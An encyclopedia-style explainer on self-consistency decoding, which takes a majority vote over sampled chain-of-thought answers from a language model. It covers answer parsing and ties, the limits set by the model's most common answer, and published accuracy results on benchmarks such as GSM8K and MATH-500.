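# Self-consistency decoding and sampling-based test-time scaling in large language models

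## How language models produce answers and why one might sample many

Self-consistency is a method for getting more accurate answers from a large language model. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in each attempt, and keeps the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions. It is a form of test-time scaling, a family of methods that use more computation when a model answers a question. Self-consistency needs no extra training or second model, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer, and on some questions the most common answer remains wrong no matter how many times the user asks.

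### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives positive numbers that add up to one, which are the probabilities of each token coming next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model's output is this whole distribution and that choosing a token from it is a separate decision. Engineers call that decision decoding. The software appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model again, and repeats until an end marker appears.

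Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question gives nearly the same output each time. Random sampling instead draws each token in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one segment per token. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line, so the dart lands elsewhere more than half the time. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Low values favour the most likely tokens, and high values give rarer ones a better chance. Most software also removes the least likely tokens before the draw. Otherwise, if implausible tokens together had a 3% probability at each step, a 500-token output would almost certainly contain at least one, and everything the model wrote afterwards would depend on it.

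Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but this does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose a solution can open in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The best continuation of the first opening has probability 0.5, and the best continuation of the second has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best text with the second opening has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Any single text also carries very little of the total probability. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, random sampling produces the greedy text only about once in 270 draws. Someone who wants an answer needs to know the combined probability of all the texts that end in that answer, and one greedy output gives no estimate of it.

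### Writing out the steps

This matters more when the model writes a long text before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked examples before each question, with the intermediate steps written out, so that the model would write out its own steps too. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers. When they also contained steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

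Including examples with worked steps in the prompt at least roughly doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. Wei and colleagues also tested two variations. In one, the model replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the worked steps available when the model produces the answer. Developers have since trained the reasoning models now in wide use to write such steps without examples in the prompt.

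### How one slip reaches the answer

The same dependence makes a single path fragile, because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example from PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between them. Under greedy decoding, the model subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15, and answered 40 instead of 25. In another of their examples, Sam has 10 socks, throws away 3 and buys 36. A smaller model, LaMDA-137B, also using greedy decoding, set up the right sum, 10 + 36 − 3, but evaluated it as 41 instead of 43.

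Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that autoregressive language models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. This is less true of reasoning models, which often recheck and revise earlier steps. But errors that these models fail to catch still make longer solutions less likely to be right. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a two-step solution is right about 90% of the time and an eight-step solution about 66%.

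How much a second attempt would help depends on the kind of error. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA-137B's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. A second random draw has a fair chance of avoiding an arithmetic slip, but whether it would fix a misreading is less clear, since the same misreading may well recur.

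### Many routes to one answer

When Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM-540B on the bike problem, two of the samples reached 25 by different routes. One subtracted both distances from the total, 60 − 20 − 15. The other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Self-consistency relies on the observation that a problem requiring some thought often has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Suppose ten samples on Henry's trip give 25 four times, 40 twice, and 45, 35, 20 and 5 once each. The correct answer, 25, is still the most common even though six of the ten samples are wrong.

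Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and it can fail, as it does for one problem in an appendix of model solutions printed by Cobbe and colleagues. Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 for every 100 books, and the question is how many books each school gets. The answer is 1,800. Two solutions from a 6-billion-parameter model both took $500 as the price of a single book and gave 18. Two solutions from a 175-billion-parameter model gave 500 and 162. A vote among these four would return 18, the only answer that occurs twice and the only one that comes from a natural mistake. Cobbe and colleagues picked their examples for variety, so this case doesn't show how common such shared mistakes are. Voting's usefulness on a given task depends largely on how often they occur.

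### What came before

Drawing many samples was not new in 2022. The difficulty was choosing among them, and earlier methods did so in other ways.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to choose among sampled solutions. They first trained a generator on the GSM8K training problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. The verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was right. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one. The smaller model's accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that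 the verifier scores highly.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* also reports combining the verifier with a vote on the final answer. With 100 samples, it worked best to count only the votes of the three to five samples the verifier ranked highest. With 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30. Self-consistency uses a vote without a verifier, so it doesn't need thousands of problems with known answers to train one.

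Sample-and-rank requires fewer resources and selects an answer using the model's own probabilities. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) used it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* for Meena, a Google chatbot. They drew 20 candidate replies and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This gave livelier conversation than the search methods common at the time. On reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy much less than a vote over the same number of samples. This is probably because their models assigned similar length-adjusted probabilities to all solutions, right or wrong, so ranking by probability did little to separate them.

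A third approach was to ask several different models and let them vote. Wang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K and reported that weaker models lowered accuracy. PaLM-540B scored 56.5% alone with greedy decoding, but 36.9% when paired with LaMDA-137B, which scored 17.1% alone. However, two models that disagree have no majority, and if chance breaks the tie, the pair's expected score is the average of its members' scores, here 36.8%. Their one trio, which added an early GPT-3 model to the pair, scored 33.3%, but two of its three members were far weaker than PaLM. These results don't show how a vote among equally good models would perform.

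### Where the extra computation goes

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines test-time scaling as giving a model more computation while it answers, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A developer pays for a training run once and every later answer benefits from it, whereas someone who draws 20 samples per question pays for about 20 times as much generated text every time.

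Test-time computation can be scaled in parallel or sequentially. Parallel scaling means drawing several independent samples, such as ten separate attempts at Henry's bike trip. Sequential scaling means building on earlier work, such as one attempt that the model then checks and rewrites nine times. Parallel samples can run at the same time, and an error in one cannot spread to the others, but no sample can use what another has found. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, class self-consistency as parallel. Their sequential examples include Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its last answer and writes a new one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes parallel repeated sampling as the most common form of test-time scaling. A reasoning model that writes for longer before it answers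 uses its extra computation sequentially. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, class such models separately, as "internal scaling", because they have learned in training how long to continue.

Researchers mostly compare these methods on questions with short answers that a program can mark. Besides GSM8K, four sets of questions recur:

- MATH, a collection of competition problems that are generally harder than those in GSM8K, and MATH-500, a selection of 500 of them;
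- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with 15 problems per paper, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999;
- GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four answer options each.

Current frontier models have largely solved GSM8K and MATH-500, and results on them are now mainly of historical interest.

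Interpreting such results requires distinguishing coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, from selection, the task of choosing one answer without knowing which is correct. If nine samples on the bike trip problem give 40 and one gives the correct answer, 25, the samples cover the problem, but a majority vote selects 40.

The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same hundredfold increase, the largest improvement from any of their selection methods (majority voting and trained scoring models) was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

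Some of that coverage is probably due to luck. On MATH, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as covered if any sample had the right final answer, regardless of the reasoning, and a model has many chances to guess correctly in 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample, reached 57% coverage with 10,000. High coverage is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can solve problems unless something can check the samples. Code often comes with tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, so in those fields higher coverage means more solved problems. Word problems usually have no such check, so the user has to select an answer another way, such as by a vote.

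## Running a majority vote over reasoning paths

Self-consistency needs only a short program around a model that can write out its steps. For each question, the program has to:

1. prompt the model to reason and then state a final answer in a set form;
2. draw m samples from the same prompt, independently and with a temperature above zero, so that they can differ;
3. parse the final answer from each sample and set the reasoning aside;
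4. normalise the answers, so that "$18" and "18" count as the same;
5. count the samples behind each answer;
6. return the answer with the highest count, with a rule fixed in advance for ties.

For the first step, Wang and colleagues used worked examples from Wei and colleagues, each ending with "The answer is" and the answer. Voting improved accuracy even when the examples were flawed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the worked steps with random ones, LaMDA-137B scored 14.9% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 23.4% with a vote over 40 samples. With no examples, only an instruction to think step by step, voting raised PaLM-540B's score from 43.0% to 69.2%.

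Write aᵢ for the answer parsed from sample i. The rule in steps 5 and 6 is then

answer = argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not, and argmax picks the a with the largest sum. Despite the name "majority vote", the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. The difference matters in practice. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, computed the accuracy of nine-sample votes for 104 pairings of a recent reasoning model with a task. Accuracy was a median of 5.78 percentage points higher than it would have been if the correct answer had needed more than half of the nine samples.

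### Summing over the paths

A sample consists of a reasoning path r and an answer a, and for a question x the model produces the two together with probability p(r, a | x). The probability of the answer by itself is the sum over every path that leads to it:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x)

Statisticians call this marginalising over r. There are far too many paths to add up directly, but sampling gives an estimate. Each sample ends in a with probability p(a | x), so the share of m samples that end in a equals that probability on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For an answer with probability 0.4 and 40 samples, the standard error is about 0.08. Here p(a | x) is the probability after temperature and any removal of unlikely tokens have altered the model's distribution.

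Henry's bike trip shows how the sum can favour a different answer from the one the most likely path gives. Greedy decoding answered 40, and the sampled paths reached 25 by two routes. Suppose that the greedy path is the most likely single text, with probability 0.08, and that 12 other paths to 40 have probability 0.01 each, for a total of 0.20. Suppose also that the model can word each of the two routes to 25 in 20 ways, each with probability 0.01. The paths to 25 then have a total probability of 0.40, although each is much less likely than the greedy path.

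### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models, all long since superseded: UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B, GPT-3 (in two versions) and PaLM-540B. They compared one greedy output with a vote over 40 samples and averaged the vote's accuracy over ten runs. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous US Albany.

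| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single greedy output, and the majority vote added 17.9 points. The newer model therefore accounts for only 1.5 points of the improvement over the earlier result.

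Majority voting did not improve some of the weakest results. On a task that requires joining the last letters of four words, accuracy stayed at 0.0% for UL2-20B and 8.2% for LaMDA-137B. If a model almost never produces the correct answer, that answer cannot win the vote.

On a few language tasks, writing out the steps made a single output less accurate, but voting raised accuracy above that of answering directly. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-540B scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with one reasoning path and 88.4% with a vote. Comparing the vote with the direct answer does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of extra samples, because the direct answer was a single output.

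### From one sample to forty

Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. The table below shows results for UL2-20B on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five answer options, and MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. It also includes beam search, an older decoding method that extends a fixed number of partial texts one token at a time, keeping only the most probable at each step. With a single beam, it is the same as greedy decoding.

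| Accuracy (%) with this many samples or beams | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, vote over random samples | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| AQuA, vote over beams | 23.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| AQuA, most probable beam | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| MultiArith, vote over random samples | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| MultiArith, vote over beams | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
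| MultiArith, most probable beam | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.5 |

A single random sample was less accurate than greedy decoding on both tasks, so the first few extra samples only recovered the accuracy lost to randomness. With five samples, the vote was slightly more accurate than greedy decoding, though by less than the standard deviation between runs. That deviation shrank with more samples, falling on AQuA from 2.5 points with one sample to 0.5 with 40.

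Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which they expected to bring most of the gain. UL2-20B gained 7.2 points on AQuA between 1 and 40 samples, 5.2 of them by the fifth sample. On MultiArith, it gained 5.2 points over the same range, but only 2.8 of them by the tenth sample. The model was very weak on these tasks (guessing would score 20% on AQuA), so its results are a poor guide to where a stronger model levels off.

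### What the comparisons show about diversity

Beam search is a useful comparison because it also produces many outputs. With UL2-20B on AQuA, the most probable beam became steadily less accurate as the search widened. A vote over 40 beams was more accurate than the most probable beam but trailed a vote over 40 random samples by 2.7 points on AQuA and 3.9 on MultiArith. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of diversity among beams. Beams often differ by only a few words, so they tend to share the same mistake, and 40 near-copies of one solution provide little more information than one copy. Beams are also not random draws, so an answer's share of them does not estimate its probability.

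The model's own probabilities are a poor guide for choosing among diverse samples, as the weak results of sample-and-rank showed, and using them to weight the votes did not help either. On GSM8K with PaLM-540B, a plain count of votes scored 74.4%, while weighting each vote by the sample's full probability scored 59.9%. One reason is that full probability favours short solutions. If every token has probability 0.9, a 60-token solution is about 68 times as probable as a 100-token one. The other reason is that sampling already favours probable paths, so weighting by probability counts it twice. In the bike trip example, the expected weight per sample is the sum of the squared path probabilities. This is 0.08² + 12 × 0.01² = 0.0076 for the answer 40 and 40 × 0.01² = 0.0040 for 25, so the weighted vote would tend to return 40, the wrong answer.

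Wang and colleagues also tried normalised weights, which use the geometric mean of a solution's token probabilities and so remove most of the effect of length. This scored 74.1%, almost the same as the plain count, probably because these means differ little between solutions.

One can also vary the prompt and keep greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the worked examples 40 times, took one greedy output for each order, and held a vote. LaMDA-137B scored 19.2% on GSM8K this way, against 17.1% for one greedy output and 27.7% for a vote over 40 random samples. A vote over only three outputs, each from a differently written set of examples, scored 18.6%. On PaLM-540B, 40 orderings scored 59.6% and 40 sets of examples scored 58.9%, against 74.4% for self-consistency. Combining self-consistency with different sets of examples gave 75.4%, and combining it with shuffling gave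 73.8%. Changing the prompt therefore seems to leave many of the same errors in place, while randomness within the reasoning gives the model more chances to avoid them.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. When the examples contained bare equations instead of sentences, voting raised LaMDA-137B's score only from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues suggested that short equations leave less room for different reasoning paths. But the model was also much worse at solving problems in this format, which could by itself explain the small gain.

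### Reading the answers

The program votes on parsed answers, so a faulty parser can change the result even if the model's reasoning is sound. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". They also cut each output at the next "Q:", which opened each question in the prompt. Older models often went on to write and answer a new question, and a parser that took the last answer in the output would have picked up the wrong one.

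In another of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. LaMDA-137B answered 14 under greedy decoding, and five samples ended in "$26", "18", "$14", "18" and "$18". With the dollar signs removed, 18 has three votes. A program that compares the raw text counts only two for "18", and one more sample ending in "$14" would produce a tie. Similarly, a search pattern that does not allow for commas extracts only the 1 from "1,800".

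Some outputs contain no answer to parse. When asked how many ways there are to choose 2 oranges from 10, LaMDA-137B wrote that there were 10 ways but didn't choose one of the lettered options. How often this happens depends on the model and the parser. Gui and colleagues compared two parsers on MATH-500 outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. With a parser built for mathematical expressions, a nine-sample vote scored 54.92%. With a parser that kept only the last boxed expression, exactly as written, 36.5% of outputs had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.36%. For a further-trained version of the same model, only 1.28% of outputs lacked a usable box, and the choice of parser changed accuracy by 0.12 points.

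The program also needs a rule for outputs without an answer. Programs usually exclude them from the vote, as *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) does. A program that stores every failure as the same empty string will instead treat "no answer" as a candidate. Suppose nine samples give A three times, B twice and nothing readable four times. A wins by three votes to two if the program excludes the failures, but "no answer" wins with four votes if it counts them as one answer.

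Gui and colleagues measured the effect of this choice. On two recent sets of multiple-choice science questions, where failures were rare, it changed accuracy by at most 0.30 points. They also tested older outputs from two models, 22.64% of which had no valid answer. In the worst case, Vicuna-13B on a test of spotting sarcasm, accuracy was 68.29% when failures were treated as abstentions and 19.18% when they were counted as votes for the same answer.

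A parser can recover more answers by trying several rules in turn. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) describes one that first looks for the marker requested in the prompt, then for boxed expressions, numbers and concluding phrases. It records failures to find an answer, wrong answers, and crashes or timeouts as separate categories. The fallback rules can introduce errors, since the last number in a text may be an intermediate result. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a different approach used by MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics competitions. If the parser met a formatting error, MathArena asked the model to restate the answer. A second language model also judged the answers, and people reviewed the disagreements, which affected fewer than 1% of answers. In August 2026 MathArena replaced the parser with one based on a language model.

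### Answers that match in value but not in form

A correct answer can lose the vote when reasoning paths write it in different ways. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are equal, and notes that symbolic algebra software is the common remedy. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) instead prompts a language model with the whole list of answers to treat forms such as 0.75, 3/4 and 75% as one answer and return the most frequent. For multiple-choice questions, converting each answer to its option letter lets "45" and "(a)" count together if option (a) is 45.

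*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) tested how grouping answers affects majority voting on difficult MATH problems, using five samples per problem from the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Grouping answers by symbolic equivalence scored 4.67 points higher than a vote that only normalized the text. In 30.93% of cases, the software could not produce a form to compare, so the program returned the first sample.

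Gui and colleagues found much less to gain from merging equivalent answers after a good mathematical parser had processed them. In one problem, four correct samples gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and their parser counted these as different answers. It split correct answers this way on 123 of the 500 problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but merging all the correct forms would have raised accuracy by only 0.84 points, presumably because one form usually had enough votes to win alone. They used the answer key to merge the forms, as a reference point. Users have no answer key, so an evaluation that groups answers this way overstates what the vote can do in practice.

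Normalising too aggressively causes the opposite error, where votes for different answers are counted as votes for the same one. This happens when the normaliser treats 0.33 as 1/3 or drops the units from 5 km and 5 m.

### Samples that stop early

Every model runs with a limit on output length, which was 128 tokens for GPT-3 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A sample that reaches the limit before stating its answer should be left out of the vote. If a quarter of 40 samples are cut off this way, the vote includes only 30 answers, although all 40 samples used compute.

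A fallback parser that takes the last number in the output can make this worse. One correct path on Henry's trip first works out that the second stop was at mile 45, then subtracts 20. If the output stops after the first step, the parser records a vote for 45. Several samples that follow this path and stop at the same point would all be counted as votes for the same wrong answer.

Missing votes also bias the result against long paths, which are the most likely to hit the length limit. A correct method that takes many steps therefore loses more votes than a short mistaken one. Most software reports whether an output ended naturally or reached the limit. If many samples reached it, raising the limit may help more than drawing more samples.

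### Breaking ties

Wang and colleagues broke ties by choosing the answer that came first. For independent samples in the order they were drawn, this is equivalent to choosing at random among the tied answers. But if the program runs the samples in parallel and lists them as they finish, short outputs come first, so the rule favors their answers. Gui and colleagues and *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* both avoid this problem by explicitly choosing at random.

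Ties are uncommon in large votes, but how often they occur depends on the task. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined sets of 50 samples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The top answers tied in 7.5% of sets on AIME and in 0.8% on GPQA, where far fewer answers are possible. Their program broke ties by choosing the lowest label, which can favour small numbers on AIME. Breaking ties at random instead barely changed their results.

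With only two samples, every disagreement is a tie. If each sample is correct with probability p, both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). Breaking ties at random picks the correct answer in half of the latter cases, for a total of p² + p(1 − p) = p. This is no more accurate than a single sample, so a plain vote needs at least three samples to help. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes two alternatives to a random choice: drawing more samples until one answer leads, or reporting that there was no consensus, which suits a user who can pass the question to a person.

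Logs kept for evaluating the vote later should include the parsed answer from every sample, including failures, and not just whether it was correct. Right and wrong marks alone don't show whether the wrong answers agree with each other, which can change the result of the vote. Gui and colleagues give an example with 20 samples, eight correct and 12 wrong. If the 12 wrong samples all give the same answer, a vote over nine samples drawn at random from the 20 is correct 20.5% of the time. If they all differ, it is correct 97.8% of the time.

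## Checking whether a vote can help on a given task

Whether more samples help also depends on whether the wrong samples agree with each other. As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to that question. More samples therefore make the vote more accurate if the modal answer is correct, but eventually make it wrong almost every time if the modal answer is wrong.

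### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

The proof requires independent samples from the same distribution, which a program gets by sending the same prompt repeatedly with the same settings. Suppose the probability of the most likely answer, A, exceeds the runner-up's probability by a margin γ.

1. Pick any other answer, B. Score each sample +1 if it gives A, −1 if it gives B and 0 otherwise. A has more votes than B whenever the total score is positive.
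2. The expected score of one sample is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which is at least γ.
3. By the law of large numbers, the average score over m samples approaches this positive number as m grows. The probability that A ties with B or trails it therefore shrinks to zero.
4. The model can give only finitely many answers, so the sum of these probabilities over all of A's rivals also shrinks to zero. In the limit, A beats every rival.

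Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove the result in this way. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) adds a guarantee for a finite number of samples. With k possible answers, the vote returns the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (k − 1) · exp(−mγ²/2)

With five possible answers and a lead γ of 0.3, 98 samples guarantee at least a 95% chance that the vote picks the model's most likely answer. With a lead of 0.1, the same guarantee takes 877 samples, because the required number grows with 1/γ². In practice, fewer samples are usually enough.

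The proof does not depend on which answer is correct. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement, the share of samples that give the winning answer, approaches the modal answer's probability whether or not that answer is right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* shows that if the correct answer and one wrong answer are equally likely and more likely than any other, the vote's chance of being correct approaches one half as the number of samples grows.

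Apart from such ties, the vote's accuracy on each question approaches either 1 or 0 as more samples are drawn. Its accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Drawing more samples from the same setup does not change the ceiling, though a different prompt, temperature or model can.

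### Two answers and many answers

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about the two-answer case in 1785. If each member of a jury is independently right with the same probability p, and p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to 1.

A yes-or-no question put to a language model fits this description. With three samples, the majority is correct if all three are correct or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.6, accuracy rises to 0.648 with three samples and 0.683 with five. If p is below one half, the theorem implies that voting lowers accuracy. For p = 0.4, accuracy falls to 0.352 with three samples and 0.317 with five.

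The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real juries rarely meet both of Condorcet's conditions at once. Jurors who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent overall. Their votes may be independent once the evidence is fixed, but when that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Repeated samples from a model have the same problem, since they are independent for any given question, but on some questions the model is usually wrong. The encyclopedia also gives the limit of the majority's accuracy over a mixture of cases, assuming that helpful evidence is at least as common as equally misleading evidence. This limit is the modal ceiling for two answers, which equals the share of cases in which jurors are usually right plus half the share in which they are right exactly half the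 time.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with far fewer than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that it only needs to be more probable than each individual wrong answer. They also calculated how often it wins outright, counting ties as failures. Each row lists the correct answer's probability first.

| Probabilities of the answers | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes | 301 votes |
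|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 | about 1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 | about 1 |

When a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.35 and its errors are scattered across many different answers, an 11-sample vote picks the correct answer about as often as when that probability is 0.51 but one wrong answer is nearly as common. With 51, 101 or 301 samples, voting succeeds far more often in the first case. Single-sample accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well voting will work.

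Now suppose that the correct answer has probability 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.45, and many rare answers share the remaining 0.20. With ten samples, coverage (the probability that at least one sample is correct) is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 0.987. The vote is correct about 36% of the time, slightly more often than a single sample, because the rare answers seldom win the vote. With more samples, the vote's accuracy falls to about 24% at 40 samples, 13% at 100 and 1% at 400, while coverage approaches 1. A trial with only ten samples would not reveal this decline.

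### The gap in released logs

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting in other researchers' published logs. The GSM8K logs, from Brown and colleagues, contain 10,000 samples per problem. The MATH-500 logs, from Hugging Face, contain 256 samples per problem from a very small Meta model.

| Task and model | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
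| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | about 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a correct answer at least once for essentially every problem, but the vote failed on about one in eight. On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples, although coverage was still rising.

Despite the paper's title, voting helped in all three cases. It raised accuracy by 18 points on MATH-500, and the average then stayed level instead of falling. Most of this benefit depended on the wrong answers being scattered. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, so the correct answer won without a majority on most of the problems that voting got right.

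The MATH-500 logs also help to rule out another explanation for the plateau. If a model had good and bad runs, samples from the same run would tend to succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs and found almost no such effect, with a correlation of about 0.0007. The plateau comes from the distribution of answers to each question, which on many problems has a wrong answer at its peak. (They also derive an "effective number of samples", which concerns how precisely a benchmark score can be estimated.)

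Somewhat stronger models have the same problem. Li and Long (2026) found in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems, both for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

### How most questions can get worse while the average rises

Average accuracy can hide the questions on which voting does worse than a single sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) checked for such losses on all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, then compared the accuracy of a single random sample with the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote on each question.

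| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and, before analysing the other 151, registered a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of these questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy across the 151 questions stayed at 31.8%.

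The two results are compatible because gains can be larger than losses. If a wrong answer is the most common, the correct answer has a probability below one half, so the vote can lose at most 50 points on that question. If the correct answer is the most common of four options, it has a probability above one quarter, so the vote can gain up to 75 points.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most of the questions. Suppose that on six of ten questions, the model is right 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer is more common. On the other four, it is right 60% of the time. A single sample scores 36% on average. A vote over a very large number of samples gets the first six wrong and the last four right, which raises the score by four points to 40%.

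The headline percentages also count every loss equally. A drop in accuracy from 2% to 0% on one question counts the same as a drop of 47 points on another, although the smaller drop hardly matters to a user. If all questions are equally important, the change in average accuracy is the better measure of whether to vote. Here, voting raised average accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama, but required 64 times as many samples.

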